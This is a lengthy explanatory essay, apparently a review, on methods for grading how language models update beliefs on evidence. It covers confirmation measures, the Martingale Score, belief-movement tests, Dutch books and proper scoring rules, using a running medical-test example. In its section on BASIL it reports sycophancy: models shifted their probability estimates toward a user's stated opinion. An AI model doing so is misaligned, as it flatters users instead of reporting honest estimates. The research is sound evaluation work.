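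### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people misread weak and strong evidence by different factors, whereas a single slope for the evidence assumes the factor is the same. They measured how strong people took a signal to be by subtracting the log prior odds from the log posterior odds, which gives the logarithm of the implied likelihood ratio.

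In their first experiment, a computer picked one of two decks at random and showed each of 500 participants a card from it. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades. The researchers changed the mix to vary the log-likelihood ratio of a card from 0.02, which is almost uninformative, to 3.00, twice the strength of our medical test. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. On the best-fitting curve, people overreact to evidence with a log-likelihood ratio below about 0.58 and underreact to anything stronger. Someone on that curve who saw our patient's positive test would raise their probability from 0.10 to 0.27 instead of 0.33.

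Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people usually know which way to update but are unsure how far. They therefore treat evidence as closer to moderate strength than it is, overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. When the card carried no information, 96% of participants correctly stayed at 50%, so they were not reacting to everything. The pattern held in a second experiment with priors of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. It also appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

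Earlier experiments had mostly used strong signals, which helps explain why underreaction had seemed so general. If a test for language models used only strong evidence, a model with this pattern would also seem to underreact in general. If the test mixed weak and strong evidence, the model's errors could partly cancel out. Graders can avoid both problems by reporting the error separately for evidence of different strengths.

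### Overlapping and hand-picked evidence

When a model sees several pieces of evidence, the grader has to know how they are related. Two independent positive tests should raise the patient's probability of illness from 0.10 to 1/3 and then to 0.69. If the second result is only a copy of the first laboratory report, the probability should stay at 1/3. Most real cases fall in between. Suppose a healthy person with one false positive has a 60% chance of another, and an ill person with one positive result has a 95% chance of another. The second result then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and the probability should rise to 0.44.

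The grade can handle this as long as each reference ratio takes the earlier evidence into account. Otherwise, the same answer can look right or wrong. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Benjamin describes, two thirds of the cards in one deck were marked "X", and one third in the other. Different groups considered draws of 4 marked cards out of 6, 8 out of 12, and 40 out of 60. The correct probabilities that the cards came from the first deck were 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. The median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. The 60 cards were separate draws, so people were ignoring nearly all of the evidence. If the last 54 had been copies of the first 6, it would have been right to ignore them.

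*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) updates an AI forecaster's beliefs with an explicit form of Bayes' rule and includes an option to scale down the weight of every piece of evidence by the same factor. This could limit double counting, but it would weaken independent evidence as much as repeated evidence.

A harder problem arises when the model chooses what to look at. A model with a search engine could read only articles that support its first guess, update correctly on each one, and end up confident and wrong. Philosophers' usual answer is the requirement of total evidence, which says that a reasoner should take into account everything it knows, including how it came by the evidence. Suppose a clinic runs five independent tests on our patient and, if any are positive, shows the model just one of the positive results. An ill patient would almost certainly have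 at least one positive result, but so would 67% of healthy patients. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5 instead of 4.5, and the patient's probability of being ill should rise only to 0.14.

The choice of when to stop collecting evidence doesn't always affect what the evidence supports. Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, compares a researcher who stops after 100 coin tosses with one who stops after the 50th head. If each ends up with 50 heads in 100 tosses, their data support any given hypothesis about the coin's bias to the same degree, because the different stopping rules multiply all the likelihoods by the same constant. A model that keeps searching until the results seem satisfactory has therefore not necessarily distorted the evidence, but hiding or skipping unwelcome results can distort it.

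The total evidence a model has determines how much it should update, but does not show whether it gathered the right evidence. A model that never runs the decisive test cannot respond wrongly to the result. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) addresses this by comparing models with two exact reasoners, one that sees the same evidence they do and one that chooses its own experiments. Any grade based only on belief changes needs a similar, separate grade for how well the model searches for evidence.

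### Evidence the model already knows

Einstein's general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Most people think this supported the theory. But if a scientist is already certain of the evidence, learning it again does not change any probabilities, so every measure based on a change in probability gives the evidence a score of zero. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

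Graders often give a language model evidence that it has already learned from. For example, if a model is asked how likely it is that smoking causes lung cancer and is then shown a famous study on the subject, its estimate should hardly change, because the study or its conclusions were probably in its training data. A grader who expected a large update would penalize the model for reasoning well.

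Philosophers have two main replies. Daniel Garber suggested that what raises a scientist's confidence is the discovery that the theory implies the old evidence. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach proposed asking how much the evidence *would* change the scientist's belief if it were not yet known. A grader could ask a model to pretend not to know the evidence, but it would be hard to check that the model had succeeded. It is easier to use invented patients, or events that happened after the model's training ended.

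Huber, in *Subjective Probabilities as Basis for Scientific Reasoning?*, argues that neither reply solves a more general problem. In his example, a woman without her glasses thinks she sees her Scottish friend Stephen wearing a kilt, and gives this a probability of 0.6. It bears on the hypothesis that all Scots wear kilts. She puts on her glasses, looks again, and raises the probability to 0.9. If she were certain about the kilt, she would give the hypothesis a probability of 0.10. Her current probability for the hypothesis rises from 0.06 to 0.09 when she puts her glasses on, so certainty about the kilt would now raise it by less. As a result, the support that the kilt gives the hypothesis, measured by l, falls from 0.55 to 0.12, although one would expect it to rise as she becomes surer of the evidence.

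Garber's reply does not help, since she knew all along that the hypothesis implied Stephen was wearing a kilt. Howson and Urbach's approach can help, but only by going back to what she believed before she had any of the evidence.

### Whose probabilities?

Huber's wider argument rests on those first beliefs. If probabilities are just a person's degrees of belief, the first ones can be almost anything, so a person can choose them to make the same evidence support a hypothesis, count against it, or have no bearing on it. Bayesians usually reply that differences between priors disappear as evidence accumulates, but that reply fails here because the repaired formulas always keep the first beliefs. Huber concludes that confirmation needs some objective probability function, though he admits that philosophers turned to degrees of belief because such a function was hard to find.

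Scoring an update using only the model's own numbers has a serious weakness, because those numbers can be badly wrong. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared models' posteriors with the ones implied by their own priors and likelihoods. In one of its studies, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from OpenAI's GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Anthropic's Claude were infinite. An infinite ratio warrants complete certainty from any prior above zero, so a model that jumped to 100% would pass a test based on its own figures. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found a similar problem when it asked a model directly for a log-likelihood ratio: the answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign.

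The proposed grade avoids the worst of this problem because it takes only the prior and posterior from the model. The reference ratio comes from another source, such as a test's measured error rates. Huber's argument still means that graders must justify that ratio, which is easy for a medical test and much harder for a piece of political news.

The reference does not need a prior for the hypothesis. Halpern and Pucella (2003), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, imagine a coin that is either fair or double-headed and that lands heads on all 100 tosses. Nobody can say how likely the coin is to be double-headed without knowing how it was chosen, but the tosses are plainly strong evidence that it is double-headed. They define the weight of evidence for a hypothesis as the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the competing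 hypotheses. For the positive test, this is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or 0.82. Model D reached the same number because the weight equals the posterior from equal priors.

With only two hypotheses, this weight ranks evidence in the same order as l. With more, it avoids a problem with l. Suppose that one in ten patients without the disease has a harmless infection that sets off the test 65% of the time, and that the other nine each have a 15% chance of a false alarm. Together these give the 20% false-alarm rate used earlier. If a model wrongly estimated that half of the patients without the disease had the infection, it would calculate a false-alarm rate of 40% and a likelihood ratio of 2.25 instead of 4.5. So l does depend on a prior, in this case how common the infection is among patients without the disease. Halpern and Pucella's weights are 0.53 for the disease, 0.38 for the infection and 0.09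 for neither, however common the infection is. Comparing specific hypotheses in pairs also avoids this problem.

### What researchers have tried

As of December 2026, no published study seems to grade an AI system's changes of belief with d, r, l or Z by name. The full proposal, which combines an outside reference with a score on one of these measures, therefore appears to be untested. Several studies have used parts of it.

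Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, took their standards from confirmation theory but tested only the direction of changes in confidence and how they ranked by size. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged, and stronger evidence should raise it more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did well with supporting evidence. On science questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence was 0.85 without evidence, 0.94 with supporting evidence, and 0.71 with irrelevant evidence. These figures are hard to read as updates because each is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and the evidence often changed the answer.

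Other work uses the same formulas for different purposes. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses a log-likelihood ratio to judge whether statements are true, and *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses one to track how reliable a chain of reasoning is as it unfolds. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models follow Grether's equation to imitate people, including their mistakes.

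*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* comes closer. It gives a model a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers" and measures how this changes the model's odds that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. It correlates these changes in log-odds with log-likelihood ratios across 6,460 comparisons. The correlation alone would be a poor grade, since a model that always moved a third as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The slopes are more informative, and they ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 in the models reported, so even the best model typically moved about half as far as it should have. But the likelihoods came from the same model as the beliefs, which leaves the test open to Huber's objection. The largest model also had only about 15 billion parameters.

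*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) comes closest to testing the proposed grade, because it calculates the correct updates from a likelihood model of the game. In repeated games, the belief updates of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a slope close to 1 in early rounds, meaning the model gave each new move about the right weight. The slope fell below 1 in later rounds, when the model gave new moves too little weight.

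## Testing updates for consistency without an answer key

For a medical test, the reference update comes from measured error rates, but few questions come with such figures. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, imagine Abigail, who is following a presidential election. Her probability of a Republican win starts at 35%, rises to 54% and then 78% after two revelations, and drops to 44% after an economic forecast. A grader could ask political experts how much each piece of news should have changed her estimate. Augenblick and Rabin argue that rational changes of belief have a recognisable form, which an observer can check for without the experts, the election result or any knowledge of politics.

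### Updates should not be predictable

The form comes from the rule that a prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. Before our patient takes the test, there is a 27% chance of a positive result, which would move the probability of illness to 1/3. There is a 73% chance of a negative one, which would move it to 1/73. The expected probability after the test is therefore

0.27 × 1/3 + 0.73 × 1/73 = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10

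which is the prior. This works for any hypothesis H and any set of possible results. Multiplying P(H|E) by P(E) gives the probability that H is true *and* E occurs, and adding this up over every result that could occur gives P(H) again. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents this martingale property as a basic fact about Bayesian beliefs.

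A rational reasoner can expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction. Someone who assigns a claim a probability of 0.10 today and knows that tomorrow's evidence will move it to 0.25 on average should already assign it 0.25.

This is enough to show that model B, which moved from 0.10 to 0.90 after a positive result, is inconsistent. If 27% of such patients test positive, B's average belief after the test is at least 0.27 × 0.90, or 0.243, even if its belief drops to zero after every negative result. A grader could detect this from B's answers alone, without knowing the test's error rates or who was ill.

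### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a grade for language models. They take a model's belief before and after some reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, the average change, counting falls as negative, is 0.08 higher for beliefs that start at 0.90 than for those that start at 0.10.

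The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket; contentious opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments; and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves, with no system prompt, a prompt to doubt their own beliefs, or a prompt to argue only for what they already believed. GPT-4o then read the reasoning as an outside observer and gave its own probability after each step, so "belief" here means what the text would lead a reader to think.

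With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The scores are per reasoning step, so the effect may build up over a long chain. For every model and prompt, the chain-of-thought score was higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting, which is worrying because nobody can check opinions against an outcome.

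The paper-review figure ignores the scores' minus signs. The correct average is 0.057. All three negative scores came from paper review with the prompt to argue only for existing beliefs, which should have produced the most entrenchment. In forecasting, the prompts had the expected effect, with average chain-of-thought scores of 0.062 for the one-sided prompt, 0.031 for no prompt, and 0.018 for the self-critical prompt.

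Debate seemed to help. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed reliably from zero. But the models also changed their beliefs less in debates than in chains of thought. Shrinking every change also shrinks the slope, so some of the improvement may just reflect smaller changes in belief.

The choice of judge probably matters less. Beliefs from three other language models correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those from two people, who each judged about 20 problems, correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

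He and colleagues also checked whether entrenchment goes with inaccuracy by comparing each setup's Brier score with the absolute value of its Martingale Score. In forecasting, setups with larger Martingale Scores were less accurate. On the fitted line for chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which a forecaster would get by always answering 0.50. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. The link did not appear in paper review, and He and colleagues suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the truth. That may be right, but the evidence for the link then comes from only one domain. They also describe the link as causal, but a correlation between setups can't establish that, even with statistical controls for the model and the prompt.

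Even reasoning that improves a model's forecasts can produce a positive score. Suppose a model is underconfident at first. It gives a probability of 0.30 on questions where the answer is yes 20% of the time and 0.70 where it is yes 80% of the time, and reasoning then moves its average beliefs to 0.20 and 0.80. Its forecasts have improved, but its Martingale Score is +0.50. The error was in the first guesses, as it was for model D, and the score counts it against the reasoning. This could account for some of the positive scores, since He and colleagues found that updates tended slightly to move toward the truth. It would not explain why larger scores went with worse forecasts.

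The score also misses one kind of predictable update because it ignores the constant in the equation. A model that raised every probability by 0.10 would score zero.

Random error in the measured prior pushes the score down. If a judge puts the first belief too high, the next one will tend to be lower, and the model will seem to have backed off. For a rational reasoner, the slope becomes minus the share of the variance in measured priors that is due to error. If true priors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope is −0.06, which is larger in magnitude than the average forecasting score. So random error can hide entrenchment but is unlikely to have created it here.

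### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin get a different test out of the same property. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.50 and zero when the reasoner is certain, and they measure movement as the squared change in belief. For an update from p to q, some algebra gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed before the evidence arrives, and p − q averages zero for a rational reasoner. Expected movement must therefore equal the expected fall in uncertainty, so a person who changes their mind a lot should, on average, become much more certain.

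In the disease case, a positive result raises the probability by 0.233 and a negative one lowers it by 0.086. Squaring these changes and weighting them by the probabilities of the two results, 0.27 and 0.73, gives an expected movement of 0.020. Uncertainty starts at 0.09 and averages 0.070 after the test, so it also falls by 0.020.

The next table shows the results of both tests for our models. We assume that B puts the medical test's false alarm rate at 1 in 90 healthy patients, and that C's probability drops to 0.093 after a negative result.

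| Model | After a positive | After a negative | Average belief after the test | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.25 | 0.179 | 0.058 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.093 | 0.10 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| One that never updates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Model B fails both tests. Model C passes both, and so does the model that ignores all evidence, which would also get a Martingale Score of exactly zero. Waiting to learn who was ill would mean using an answer key, and even that would barely reveal C's errors. The expected movement from C's updated beliefs to the truth is 0.087, close to the remaining uncertainty of 0.090, because C's beliefs move too much for patients who tested positive and too little for those who tested negative, and the two errors nearly cancel.

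Augenblick and Rabin connect the movement test to known biases. In a simple model with one piece of evidence, they show that the beliefs of people who neglect the prior or overreact to evidence move too much relative to how much their uncertainty falls. The beliefs of people who cling to the prior or underreact move too little. A single series of beliefs can sometimes show excess movement. For example, a rational reasoner who starts at 0.50 has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, and a jump to 0.90 followed by four swings between 0.90 and 0.10 would exceed that. A single series can't show too little movement, because the reasoner may have received little evidence.

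Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and people who revised theirs a lot on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once the researchers had removed some very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

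A loose comparison suggests that people change their beliefs too much and language models too little. When priors average 0.50, the excess movement per update is −2 times the variance of the priors times the Martingale Score, so a positive score means too little movement. The comparison is loose because the people were reacting to months of news, while the models in the study by He and colleagues were mostly thinking over information they already had. Measurement error also increases apparent movement, although Augenblick and Rabin find that a reasonably small amount makes little difference.

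The test detects only a tendency to drift toward or away from 0.50. The term 2p − 1 is zero at 0.50, so a person who always went from 0.50 to 0.75 would pass.

### Asking the model how strong the evidence is

Asking a model how accurate it thinks a test is can expose a failure to update. Suppose C starts with a 10% probability that a patient is ill, and says that 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones test positive. Those figures imply a probability of about 33% after a positive result, so C's answer of 12% contradicts them. Finding this inconsistency requires neither a known outcome nor an expert.

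*BASIL* asks models for four probabilities, each in a separate prompt: the probability of an outcome, the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs, the probability of the evidence if it does not, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. The model's error is the difference between its last answer and the value Bayes' rule gives when applied to the other three. The questions concern how conversations will end, whether actions are moral, and what different cultures find acceptable.

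To measure sycophancy, *BASIL* repeats the question with an opinion attached. In one version a third person believes that the outcome will occur, and in another the user does. Someone's opinion can be real evidence, so a model that shifts in response to the third person is not necessarily flattering anybody. A larger shift when the user holds the same opinion is harder to justify. Compared with giving no opinion, adding the user's opinion shifted Claude Haiku 4.5's estimate by 0.15 in log-odds on average, and the smallest Llama model's by 1.16. Shifts of that size would raise our patient's probability from 1/3 to 0.37 and 0.61, respectively. The third person's opinion had almost no effect on the small Llama, so nearly all of its shift occurred because the opinion was the user's. Fine-tuning this model to prefer answers close to its own Bayesian posterior reduced the shift from 1.16 to 0.70.

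The size of the error depends heavily on how the model is asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a typical error of 0.27 when asked for a probability directly and 0.50 when asked how many times out of ten it would call the statement true. Inconsistent numbers don't prove that a model has no real beliefs. As *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out, a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

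### A result that reversed

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* makes the same kind of comparison using the probabilities that models assign to words. Its two versions report opposite findings on whether larger models are more consistent. The abstract of the June 2025 version reports that larger and more capable models are less coherent, while the July version reports that they are more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between coherence and the logarithm of model size.

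The June version used the Bayesian Coherence Error, the average squared gap between a model's actual change in log-odds and the change its own likelihoods imply. The July version instead used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between those two changes.

Suppose a small model's likelihoods treat a sentence as weak evidence, implying a change of 0.2, and the model moves by 0.1. A large model's likelihoods imply a change of 2 for the same sentence, and it moves by 1. Both models move half as far as they should, but the squared gap is 0.01 for the small model and 1 for the large one. The June formula therefore penalises a model for having likelihoods that make the evidence more informative. An appendix to the July version gives the extreme case, in which a model that has learned nothing and gives every word the same probability never updates and has an error of zero.

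In June the researchers had looked for the cause in the models. In a summary, a co-author suggests that training may favour rules of thumb over consistent probabilities, and also mentions the "reversal curse", language models' trouble getting from "A is B" to "B is A". The July explanation is more convincing, partly because the coefficient is not the only evidence for it. In four of the five model families that the paper tabulates, all except GPT-2, the larger model's slope is also closer to the ideal of 1. In Qwen 2.5, for example, it rises from 0.39 to 0.48. Larger models also moved in the right direction more often in all five families. The result covers only fairly small models, without the later training that turns them into assistants.

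### Bets, repeated answers and retracted facts

Another test of consistency comes from betting. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, a combination of bets at those odds that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on various stocks. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to 0.7833. Buying bets on the first two and selling an equal bet on the third would guarantee a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake.

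The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the models by either measure gave mostly the same order (rank correlation 0.91). This is the best evidence so far that consistency goes with accuracy, but more capable models may simply be better at both. Some models may also have seen the actual stock returns in training, which would improve both scores.

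Simple changes to the prompt could add or remove incoherence. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less coherent. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt, instead of one at a time, removed nearly all the incoherence. A model that gives all its answers together can make them add up, so a good score in that format may reflect little more than arithmetic.

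These bets test a set of beliefs at one moment. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs change over time when they shouldn't. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers add no new information about the question, so the model's probabilities should stay the same on average, which is called the martingale property. The probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the model with five answers it had produced independently removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not guarantee it. A settled belief is also not necessarily a good one, since the model could just be agreeing with its own earlier answers.

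Other researchers test for consistency without using probabilities. *AGM-Bench* takes its rules from a theory of how to revise a set of beliefs when new information contradicts some of them. A reasoner should accept the new information, avoid contradicting itself, and change no more than it has to. Across 2,400 artificial scenarios, seven models nearly always followed the first two rules. They often broke the third by dropping beliefs that the new information did not affect, and after several rounds of revision they also kept facts that had been withdrawn. A probability for one hypothesis would not reveal any of these errors. However, the rules don't specify how far uncertain evidence should move a belief.

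### Perfectly consistent and wrong

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Model C's answers of 0.12 and 0.093 are also coherent, though less obviously, because they are exactly what Bayes' rule requires for a test that comes out positive for 32% of the ill and 26% of the healthy. If C reported those rates when asked, it would also pass the kind of test used in *BASIL*. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* shows more generally that whenever a set of possible posteriors averages out to the prior, some kind of evidence would make those posteriors correct.

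Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, shows that even beliefs that fail the martingale test can be consistent with Bayes' rule. If there are finitely many hypotheses and the prior gives each of them a nonzero probability, any pattern of posteriors fits Bayes' rule, given suitable beliefs about the evidence. The only update that can never fit is one that raises a probability from zero.

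In Molavi's example, a large group of people all give a hypothesis a probability of 0.50. Later, a quarter of them give it 0.80 and the rest are certain it is true. Everyone has moved in the same direction and the average is now 0.95. Each person may have updated correctly, even though this looks like a flagrant violation. If they had all thought there was a 44% chance of seeing evidence that refuted the hypothesis, and no such evidence turned up, then their updates were correct and their mistake was about what evidence to expect.

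The same defence works for model B. If only 1 in 90 healthy patients got a false alarm, a positive result should move the probability from 0.10 to 0.90. At that rate, 10% of patients would test positive, but 27% actually do. The martingale test detects this mismatch, which comes from a false belief about the test, not a misuse of Bayes' rule.

He et al. cite Molavi's paper for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality. The theorem implies the weaker claim that the property is a fair requirement only for reasoners with correct beliefs about how likely each kind of evidence is. In a later version, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi doubts that anyone can test for Bayesian updating in many settings.

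This matters less for grading than for the study of rationality, because a grader may not care whether B misused the rule or misjudged the test. If B's beliefs reliably rise from 0.10 to an average of 0.25, then its 0.10 was too low or its 0.90 was too high, and either way its user has a reason to distrust it. To find out which of B's beliefs is wrong, the grader can ask B how often healthy people test positive. But the grader needs information about the test from another source to know that B's answer, 1 in 90, is wrong.

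## The case for scoring outcomes

A grader who knows nothing about the test can still catch model B's mistake by comparing its answers with the patients' later diagnoses. B gives a 0.90 chance of illness to every patient in our group who tests positive, but only a third of those patients turn out to be ill. This is the main advantage of scoring outcomes, and it matters most when people disagree about the evidence. Political experts will agree on who won an election even if they never agree on how far an economic forecast should have moved Abigail's probability of a Republican win.

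### Scores that reward honesty

The grader still has to choose a scoring rule, and the obvious one rewards exaggeration. It sets a model's penalty to the distance between its forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 0.90 gets a penalty of 0.10 if the patient is ill and 0.90 if the patient is healthy. A third of patients with a positive test are ill. A model that honestly answers 1/3 for each of them gets an average penalty of 0.44. A model that answers 0 gets a penalty of 1 for each ill patient and none for the others, which averages only 0.33.

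Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, solves the problem. If an event has a true probability of p and the forecast is q, Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the expected score as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from the randomness of the event and is the same for every forecaster. The second part is zero when the forecast equals the true probability and positive otherwise, so honesty gets the best score on average, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. For a positive test, the first part is 0.22, and the second part is 0 for model A, 0.32 for model B and 0.05 for model C.

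The grader never has to know p. When two models answer the same questions, subtracting one average score from the other cancels the first part, and the remainder shows which model's probabilities were closer to the truth.

Another proper rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better here. A forecaster who was certain and right gets 0, and one who was certain and wrong gets minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares the second forecaster to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.

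### How quickly luck averages out

On any single patient, A loses to either B or C. How many patients does it take before A's lead is clear? Suppose A gives the true probability p and a rival's forecast is off by g. The rival's score is then worse by g² on average. From one patient to the next, A's lead varies with a standard deviation of 2g√(p(1 − p)), and averaging over n independent patients divides that by √n. The expected lead therefore reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when

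n = 16p(1 − p) / g²

| Rival's answer after a positive test | Error g | A's average lead | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (model B) | 0.567 | 0.321 | 11 |
| 0.12 (model C) | 0.213 | 0.046 | 78 |
| 0.45 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 261 |

A grader needs few patients to tell a blunder like B's from bad luck, but halving the size of the error quadruples the number needed. Even with 11 patients, B would come out ahead about 4% of the time, whenever seven or more of them happened to be ill. At these patient counts, the *expected* lead only just reaches two standard errors, so about half of all tests of this size would fall short of that threshold. A grader who wants to be nearly sure of reaching it needs about four times as many patients.

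A grader who knew that the test's likelihood ratio was 4.5 could have spotted all three errors from a single patient. Scoring outcomes takes more patients, but the grader doesn't need to know the ratio.

### Accuracy as the aim of belief

Philosophers have used the same mathematics to argue for Bayes' rule itself. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that a reasoner should expect conditionalization to lead to better beliefs than any other rule for responding to evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the proof works for any strictly proper measure of accuracy, provided the reasoner knows in advance which pieces of evidence are possible.

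In the disease case, this means choosing before the test what to believe after each possible result. Model A plans to move to 1/3 after a positive result and 1/73 after a negative one, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.070, the lowest possible. Model C's plan scores 0.087. Ignoring the test scores 0.090, and model B's plan scores 0.157, so B would do better to ignore the test.

The same figures show that scoring outcomes rewards a model for looking for evidence. If model A could choose whether to run the test, running it would improve its expected score from 0.090 to 0.070. The grade for updates described earlier gives the model no incentive to run the test.

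In Greaves and Wallace's theorem, "expected" means expected according to the reasoner's own probabilities. Model B underestimates how often healthy people get false alarms, so its plan is best according to its own probabilities, though the diagnoses would soon show that it isn't.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different worry, that pursuing accuracy can lead a reasoner away from the evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of their kind of case, someone knows only that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Their credence in heads is 0.7, which fits the evidence, but their credence in tails is 0.6, so the two add up to more than 1. A standard argument says that such credences are irrational because some coherent pair is more accurate however the coin lands. For example, switching to 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails lowers the total Brier score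 from 0.45 to 0.405 if the coin lands heads, and from 0.65 to 0.605 if it lands tails. But every coherent pair that is certain to do better puts heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, while the evidence supports 0.7, so it is unclear why someone who cares about evidence should switch.

This objection applies to the argument that credences must obey the laws of probability, but not to Greaves and Wallace's theorem. In *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, Meacham takes it to raise the broader question of whether accuracy alone can justify rules about evidence. For grading, a fairly good answer is to average scores over many outcomes. The averages reflect the evidence because the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Over many tosses, the sensible credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have the best average score, 0.42. The pair 0.55 and 0.45 averages 0.465, and the original pair averages 0.51.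 The worry still applies to a single toss.

### What a change of belief gains

Scores for outcomes are closely related to measures of confirmation. When a positive test comes back, model A raises its probability of illness from 0.10 to 1/3. If the patient is ill, A's log score rises from ln 0.10 to ln 1/3, a gain of 1.204. This gain equals r, which is defined as the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior. If the patient is healthy, A's probability for the true outcome drops from 0.90 to 2/3, and its log score falls by 0.300.

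The difference between these two results is 1.504, which equals l. So l is the gain in log score if the hypothesis is true minus the gain if it is false.

| Model | Gain if ill (r) | Gain if healthy | Difference (l) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | −0.30 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 2.20 | −2.20 | 4.39 | −0.73 |
| C | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The last column shows the average over patients who test positive, a third of whom are ill. B staked nearly three times as much as A on the same evidence and lost on average. C staked and gained very little.

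The Brier score has a similar link to d. By Aldous's formula, if the posterior is correct, staying at the prior worsens a forecaster's expected score by d², the squared distance between the prior and the posterior. For model A, that is 0.233², or 0.054. For a patient with a prior of 0.50, the same test would raise the probability to 0.818, and the expected gain from updating would be 0.101.

A grader who scores a change of belief by its outcome is therefore already using a confirmation measure. Some researchers reward a model with the measure r, or something close to it, for each reasoning step that moves it toward the right answer.

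### When ruling out a falsehood costs points

The choice of proper score has little effect on how A, B and C rank over many patients, but it can greatly change the score for a single update when there are more than two hypotheses.

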